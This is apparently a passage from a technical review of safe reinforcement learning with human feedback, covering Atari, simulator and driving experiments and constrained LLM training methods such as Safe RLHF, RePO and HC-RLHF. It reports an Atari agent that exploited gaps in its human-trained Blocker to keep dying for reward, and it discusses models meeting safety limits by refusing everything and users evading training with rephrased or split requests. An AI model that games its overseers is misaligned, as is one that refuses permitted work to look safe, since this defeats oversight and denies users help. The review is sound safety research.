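| Wrong answers | BallRun: safety labels | BallRun: preferences | DroneCircle: safety labels | DroneCircle: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.54 / 0.72 | 0.54 / 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.21 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.57 / 0.92 | 0.35 / 0.68 |
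| 20% | 0.24 / 0.92 | 0.20 / 0.08 | 0.59 / 1.20 | 0.23 / 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.29 / 1.49 | 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.61 / 1.41 | 0.18 / 0.40 |

Wrong safety labels made the policies less safe and slightly increased their reward. Wrong preferences greatly reduced the reward on DroneCircle but never caused a violation. A designer who can check only some of the answers should therefore start with the safety labels.

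As the paper states, PreSA didn't consistently outperform the other methods under noise. On BallRun with 30 per cent of safety labels wrong, Binary Alignment was safe, with a cost of 0.13 and a reward of 0.20, while PreSA was not. Oddly, Binary Alignment's cost had been higher with correct labels, at 4.79, so results on single tasks can evidently be erratic.

### Blocking dangerous actions in Atari games

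*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) is an early study that shows the effects real labelling mistakes can have. A person watched an agent learn three Atari games and could replace any dangerous action before the game carried it out. When this happened, the agent received a penalty. Two of the researchers filled this oversight role. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on these decisions, called the Blocker, took over.

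Nothing in an Atari game is truly dangerous, so the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophes. They picked only events that a last-moment change of action could prevent.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
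| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

The zeros were due to the Blocker, as the agents themselves had not fully learned the constraint. In Pong, the agent still attempted the forbidden move about once every 100 episodes after mastering the game. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action. They attribute the attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. A designer would therefore have to keep the Blocker running permanently. The Blocker also worked for other agents in Pong, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing catastrophes.

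Road Runner was harder because an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of level 1. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to stop this, and the death rate rose to almost what it was without oversight.

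Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Some of the improvement may have come from retraining itself. Still, the result suggests that random flips are too mild a test, because an agent that gains from violations learns to exploit the mistakes. The overseers had helped design the experiment, and less involved raters might make more mistakes.

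#### The cost of supervision

The researchers estimate the overseer's time $C$ as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophe examples the Blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 gives about 4.4 hours.

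Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days of continuous work. A person has to watch a safer agent for longer to find its remaining faults.

### Practising in a learned simulator

People can also teach an agent about danger before it acts in the real environment. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested this at DeepMind in a simulated arena with three apples (*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, 2022). The agent saw only images from its own viewpoint, and in one version of the arena it could fall off the edge.

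Twenty contractors first spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall. A model trained on their recordings learned to predict future images from the agent's actions. Contractors then spent ten person-hours watching videos produced by this model and drawing a curve for each, high when the agent approached an apple and negative when it came near the edge. A second model learned to predict the curves, and the agent used both models to plan its movements.

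A standard reinforcement learning agent, which received the true reward and a penalty for falling, learned to eat all three apples. Even in the best case, it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. The agent trained on human feedback ate two apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them contractors' mistakes in the recordings. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its episodes.

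Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, including the human feedback. The finished agent's safety didn't change significantly. The contractors' disapproval of going near the edge seems to have been enough.

The agent did much worse when the researchers replaced the curves with simpler feedback, the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral". It barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about ten of the first 500 videos showed an apple being eaten, so the model had few examples of success.

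This agent had no separate safety constraint, because the curves combined danger and progress in a single reward. The researchers say that a comparison with a learned constraint would be valuable future work. The contractors followed instructions on how to draw the curves, so the study shows that people can pass on a rule they are given, but it is weaker evidence of their own sense of danger. The contractors found the work extremely monotonous, and some reported mild motion sickness.

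### Taking over the controls

In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a person supervises a simulated car and takes the controls when necessary. The method gives the person's action a value of +1 and the action it replaced a value of −1. Standard value learning then spreads these values to other states, so the car learns without a reward function.

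The table compares this method with several others in the MetaDrive driving simulator. TD3 is a standard algorithm that learns from reward, and the two Lagrangian methods also had access to the true cost.

| Method | Training steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Crashes per test episode | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 86% |
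| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 | 0.47 | 70% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 73% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 11.6 | 1.18 | 51% |
| Human driver | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 97% |

Human help reduced the total number of crashes mainly by making training 25 times shorter. The crash rate per step was about the same as for TD3 and SAC-Lagrangian. This comparison may be unfair to the human-supervised method, because the other methods' averages include long periods when their agents were already experienced.

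Once the person stopped helping, the car reached its destination more often than the other trained agents, but it crashed nearly twice as often as TD3 and more than twice as often per episode as the human driver. These figures come from the best saved version of each policy, so they are probably optimistic.

A takeover doesn't show whether the person was preventing a crash or just correcting poor driving, so the car learns to imitate the person in general, with no separate limit on danger. Users' satisfaction during training is evidently a poor measure of safety. In a questionnaire, they rated how well the car followed their intentions at 4.8 out of 5, even though the finished policy averaged almost one crash per test episode.

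The method also assumes that the supervisor stays attentive and always demonstrates good driving. Users found it tiring to supervise a car whose actions were partly random, so Peng and colleagues removed the randomness. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), methods of this kind still generally burden the operator with watching the robot and deciding when to step in. The paper's method gives these decisions to a second learning agent and keeps the person as a backup.

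### How far the agents matched human judgment

The trials show that a few hours or days of human work can teach an agent a good deal about a constraint, but not that the finished agent reliably keeps to people's limits. In the Atari, apple and MetaDrive studies and in SafeQIL's test with human demonstrations, the violation counts came from fixed rules in a game or simulator. People judged the finished policies only in the PreSA and TraCeS studies, where the best result was PreSA's 85 per cent.

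People judged more than a third of the Safe RLHF variant's runs unsafe. CDT often broke the limit in benchmark tests even with the true cost, so the variant's cost model may not be the main reason. This can't be checked against an oracle agent when the labels come from people, and neither study compares the raters' verdicts on the final runs with a cost model's predictions.

It is also unclear what score a perfectly obedient agent would get. If two careful people disagree about one run in ten, no agent can satisfy both on every run. A future study could find out by having several people rate the same runs, including some driven by a careful human.

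## Language models trained with a learned cost

A chatbot can learn a safety limit in much the same way as a robot. The user's prompt is the state, and the model's whole answer is the action. People judge how helpful each answer is and, separately, how harmful it is. A reward model learns from the judgments of helpfulness, and a cost model learns from the judgments of harm. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold. People, rather than scripts, provide most of the labels in this field, but other language models usually grade the results.

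### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks raters only which of two answers is better, so they have to weigh help against harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. Safe RLHF records both which answer is more helpful and which is less harmful.

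About 200 people applied to label the data, and 70 passed the entry test. They checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They also ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ranking them separately made the raters more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

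The cost model is a language model, LLaMA-7B, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. A cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and harmful.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead. The limit $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, which left a margin. After each update, the multiplier $\lambda$ changes according to

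$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\hat C-d),$$

where $\hat C$ is a running average of the learned cost and $\alpha$ sets the speed. With $\alpha=0.04$, $\lambda=1$, a limit of −3 and an average cost of 2, the logarithm rises by 0.2 and the multiplier becomes 1.22. Unlike the multiplier in the robot experiments, this one can never reach zero, so harm always keeps some weight.

A further penalty keeps the model close to the one it started from. Robots in the benchmarks usually start untrained, so they have no earlier model to stay close to.

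Dai and colleagues applied the procedure three times, starting with the model Alpaca-7B. From the second round, researchers also wrote prompts to draw harmful answers out of the latest model and added them to the training data. On a separate set of test prompts, human raters marked 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful and 2.45 per cent of the final model's.

Human raters and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, also compared the two models' answers. Dai and colleagues report the results as Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess. These scores imply that the final model would win about 80 per cent of comparisons judged by humans on harmlessness and 89 per cent on helpfulness. For comparisons judged by GPT-4, the figures are 82 and 80 per cent.

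The human labels are the best evidence because the cost model misclassified about one answer in seven in the third round, so it could not have reliably measured a harm rate of 2 per cent. But the raters came from the team that labelled the training data, so the result shows that the model learned this team's standard, which other people might not share.

The adjustable multiplier also seems to have helped. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than Safe RLHF.

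### How safe answers offset harmful ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) object to the limit on average cost because safe answers can offset harmful ones, which they call safety compensation. For example, a model that answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5 has an average cost of −2.5, so it meets a limit of zero even though its second answer is harmful. The table compares that model (A) with one that has the same average but no harmful answers (B).

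| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average cost | Average with negative costs set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −10 | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Model B | −3 | −2 | −2.5 | 0 |

In robot tasks, this offsetting is limited because true costs can't be negative. With a threshold of 25, an episode without any unsafe steps allows only 25 extra unsafe steps elsewhere. A learned cost for text has no such lower bound. If training lowered the cost of model A's first answer from −10 to −20, the cost of its second could rise to 20 without breaking the limit, but the person who receives the harmful second answer wouldn't benefit from someone else getting a safer one.

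Peng and colleagues also started training from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under a limit on average cost didn't make it safer.

### Penalising each harmful answer

Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), sets negative costs to zero before averaging, as in the table's last column. The training objective is

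$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[R-\lambda\max(C,0)\big],$$

where $R$ and $C$ are an answer's reward and learned cost. The penalty for staying close to the starting model remains, but is left out here. In each batch, RePO trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, and weighs helpfulness against harm only for the unsafe ones. The weight $\lambda$ rises as long as any answer in the batch has a positive cost, and never falls.

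Peng and colleagues prove that this problem, with no upper limit on $\lambda$, is equivalent to requiring a learned cost of zero or less for every answer. The theorem applies to the ideal problem, not to the trained model. In practice, they cap $\lambda$ to keep it manageable, and they concede that finding a model that is safe on every answer may be impossible. The theorem also does not cover harm that the cost model misses.

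They used two starting models to compare RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that trains directly on preferences for one goal and then the other.

| Starting model and method | Average learned cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
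| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

The Alpaca results support the objection. Safe RLHF and RePO had similar average costs, but the cost model rated 9.4 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers unsafe and only 3.9 per cent of RePO's. On Llama, RePO's average cost was also much lower, so a stricter limit on average cost might have achieved part of the improvement. RePO slightly raised the average helpfulness reward on both starting models, while Safe RLHF lowered it.

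The absolute figures are less reliable. The same cost model was used to train and score RePO, but GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe. On Alpaca, the cost model rated Safe RLHF much safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 rated it less safe. The two evaluations used different sets of prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Testing the average on new prompts

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness. Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from a sample of answers, and the estimate may be too low by chance. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), sets some prompts aside before training. When training ends, it calculates an upper bound on the average cost from the model's answers to these prompts:

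$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the learned cost over $m$ answers, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is at or below the threshold, the method returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the mean cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. With a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, $t$ is about 1.28. A test on 1,000 prompts gives an upper bound of −0.1, so the model passes, but a test on 400 prompts gives a bound of 0.14, so it fails. To make failure less likely, HC-RLHF adds a safety margin to the average cost during training. This margin is at least twice as large as the one in the final test.

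The method guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose average learned cost exceeds the threshold is at most 10 per cent, or whatever error rate the designer chooses. The guarantee assumes that the average is approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to get around the training.

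Harmless answers can still offset harmful ones in this test, because it checks the average cost. If half of a model's answers had a cost of −10 and the other half a cost of 5, the upper bound from 1,000 prompts would be −2.2, and the model would pass easily even though half of its answers were harmful.

HC-RLHF fits its cost model to comparisons alone, without the safe/unsafe labels. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so the data can't show where the zero threshold belongs for any prompt. Adding 5 to the cost of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 5 from the cost of every answer to another would fit the data equally well. An average cost below zero therefore has no fixed connection to what raters consider safe, however reliable the statistical test is.

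In 30 trials with a small model, a threshold of 0 and a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the threshold. The 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is therefore 9.5 per cent, just below the permitted 10 per cent. Every model passed the final test, so the trials show that the cautious training worked but not whether the test catches unsafe models.

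Chittepu and colleagues also trained one Llama-3.2-3B model with each method at five thresholds. HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. HC-RLHF won more clearly on helpfulness, by 55 to 30.

### Successors from 2026

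*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a limit on the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model's answers and of the starting model's answers, then compares the two lists rank by rank. Ranks where the new model is worse count as zero, and the average improvement across all ranks must reach a set amount, which was 10 in the experiments.

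When every rank has equal weight, lower costs on harmless answers can still offset a lack of improvement on harmful ones. If the starting model's costs are −10 and 10 and the new model's are −30 and 10, the improvements are 20 and 0. Their average is 10, so the new model passes even though the cost of its harmful answer hasn't changed. The new model would fail under a version based on conditional value at risk, which puts all the weight on the worst answers.

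The results fit this reasoning but are not conclusive. Over three seeds, the cost model rated as safe 97 per cent of answers from the version that weights the worst answers, 93 per cent from Safe RLHF and 92 per cent from the version with equal weights. The last figure varied by about 5 points between seeds. The reward model rated the safest version less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, a smaller version of GPT-4o rated the safest version's answers better in 29 per cent of comparisons, Safe RLHF's better in 25 per cent, and the rest as ties. That difference is well within the variation between seeds.

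*Safety as a Budget* (2026) uses a different method, for models that answer questions about images. A scoring model estimates the probability that an answer gives real help with a harmful request, and training limits the average of this probability over harmful prompts only. Harmless prompts therefore can't lower the average, and no answer can score below zero. If the limit is 5 per cent, at most one in 20 of these answers can be scored as certain to help with harm. Training also limits the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, because the model could otherwise meet the first limit by refusing everything.

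Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation this scheme requires. *BSO* (2026) describes Safe RLHF as complex and computationally demanding because it trains several models in several rounds. It contrasts this with SafeDPO, which needs no cost model. If raters preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two before training, so the safe answer is always marked as preferred. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

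### PbCRL on a small language model

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, using the human-labelled Safe RLHF data. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each trained model's answers against the starting model's.

| Method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Average learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
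| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

PbCRL beat Safe RLHF by 5.6 percentage points on harmlessness, but the results have no error margins. With 200 test prompts, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The learned costs of the two methods were almost equal, so the evidence for PbCRL's advantage comes from a single judge.

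It is also unclear why the dead zone should help with text, because Li and colleagues don't show that harmful answers have the same long upper tail of costs as robot runs. They suggest instead that PbCRL is better at finding answers that are both safe and helpful, because the two tend to go together in text. Their evidence is that training for helpfulness alone also made the model less harmful. Whether safety and helpfulness go together probably depends on the prompts. A clearer answer to a medical question may be both safer and more helpful, but the two goals conflict when someone asks for help with a crime.

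### What carries over from robots

Language model training uses the same constrained problem, comparisons and adjustable multiplier, and has some of the same difficulties. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the instability of Lagrangian training, which matters because developers deploy the last version of the model, not an average over training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version used during training to meet the limits on harm, as some robot methods do. This requirement is less urgent for a chatbot trained away from users than for a robot that can hit someone.

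A chatbot can satisfy a safety constraint by refusing to answer, much as a robot can by standing still. Refusing is nearly always possible, whereas a car at full speed may have no safe action left. This makes safety easier to achieve with text, but it also makes it easier for a model to become safe by being unhelpful.

A robot's cost builds up over hundreds of steps, but Safe RLHF gives each answer a single cost when it is complete. The threshold therefore no longer corresponds to a number of unsafe steps, and the cost model doesn't have to identify which step made a run unsafe. However, Safe RLHF covers only single exchanges, so it would miss a harmful request that a user spread over several questions, each with a harmless answer.

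The test conditions differ too. Safety Gym places its hazards at random, but some of a chatbot's users search for prompts that make it fail. A low rate of harmful answers on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence of what such a user could obtain.

The biggest difference is that text has no true cost, so researchers cannot use an oracle agent to separate the cost model's errors from failures of training. They can still have people label new answers from the finished model, but Dai and colleagues' study is the only one described here that did so.
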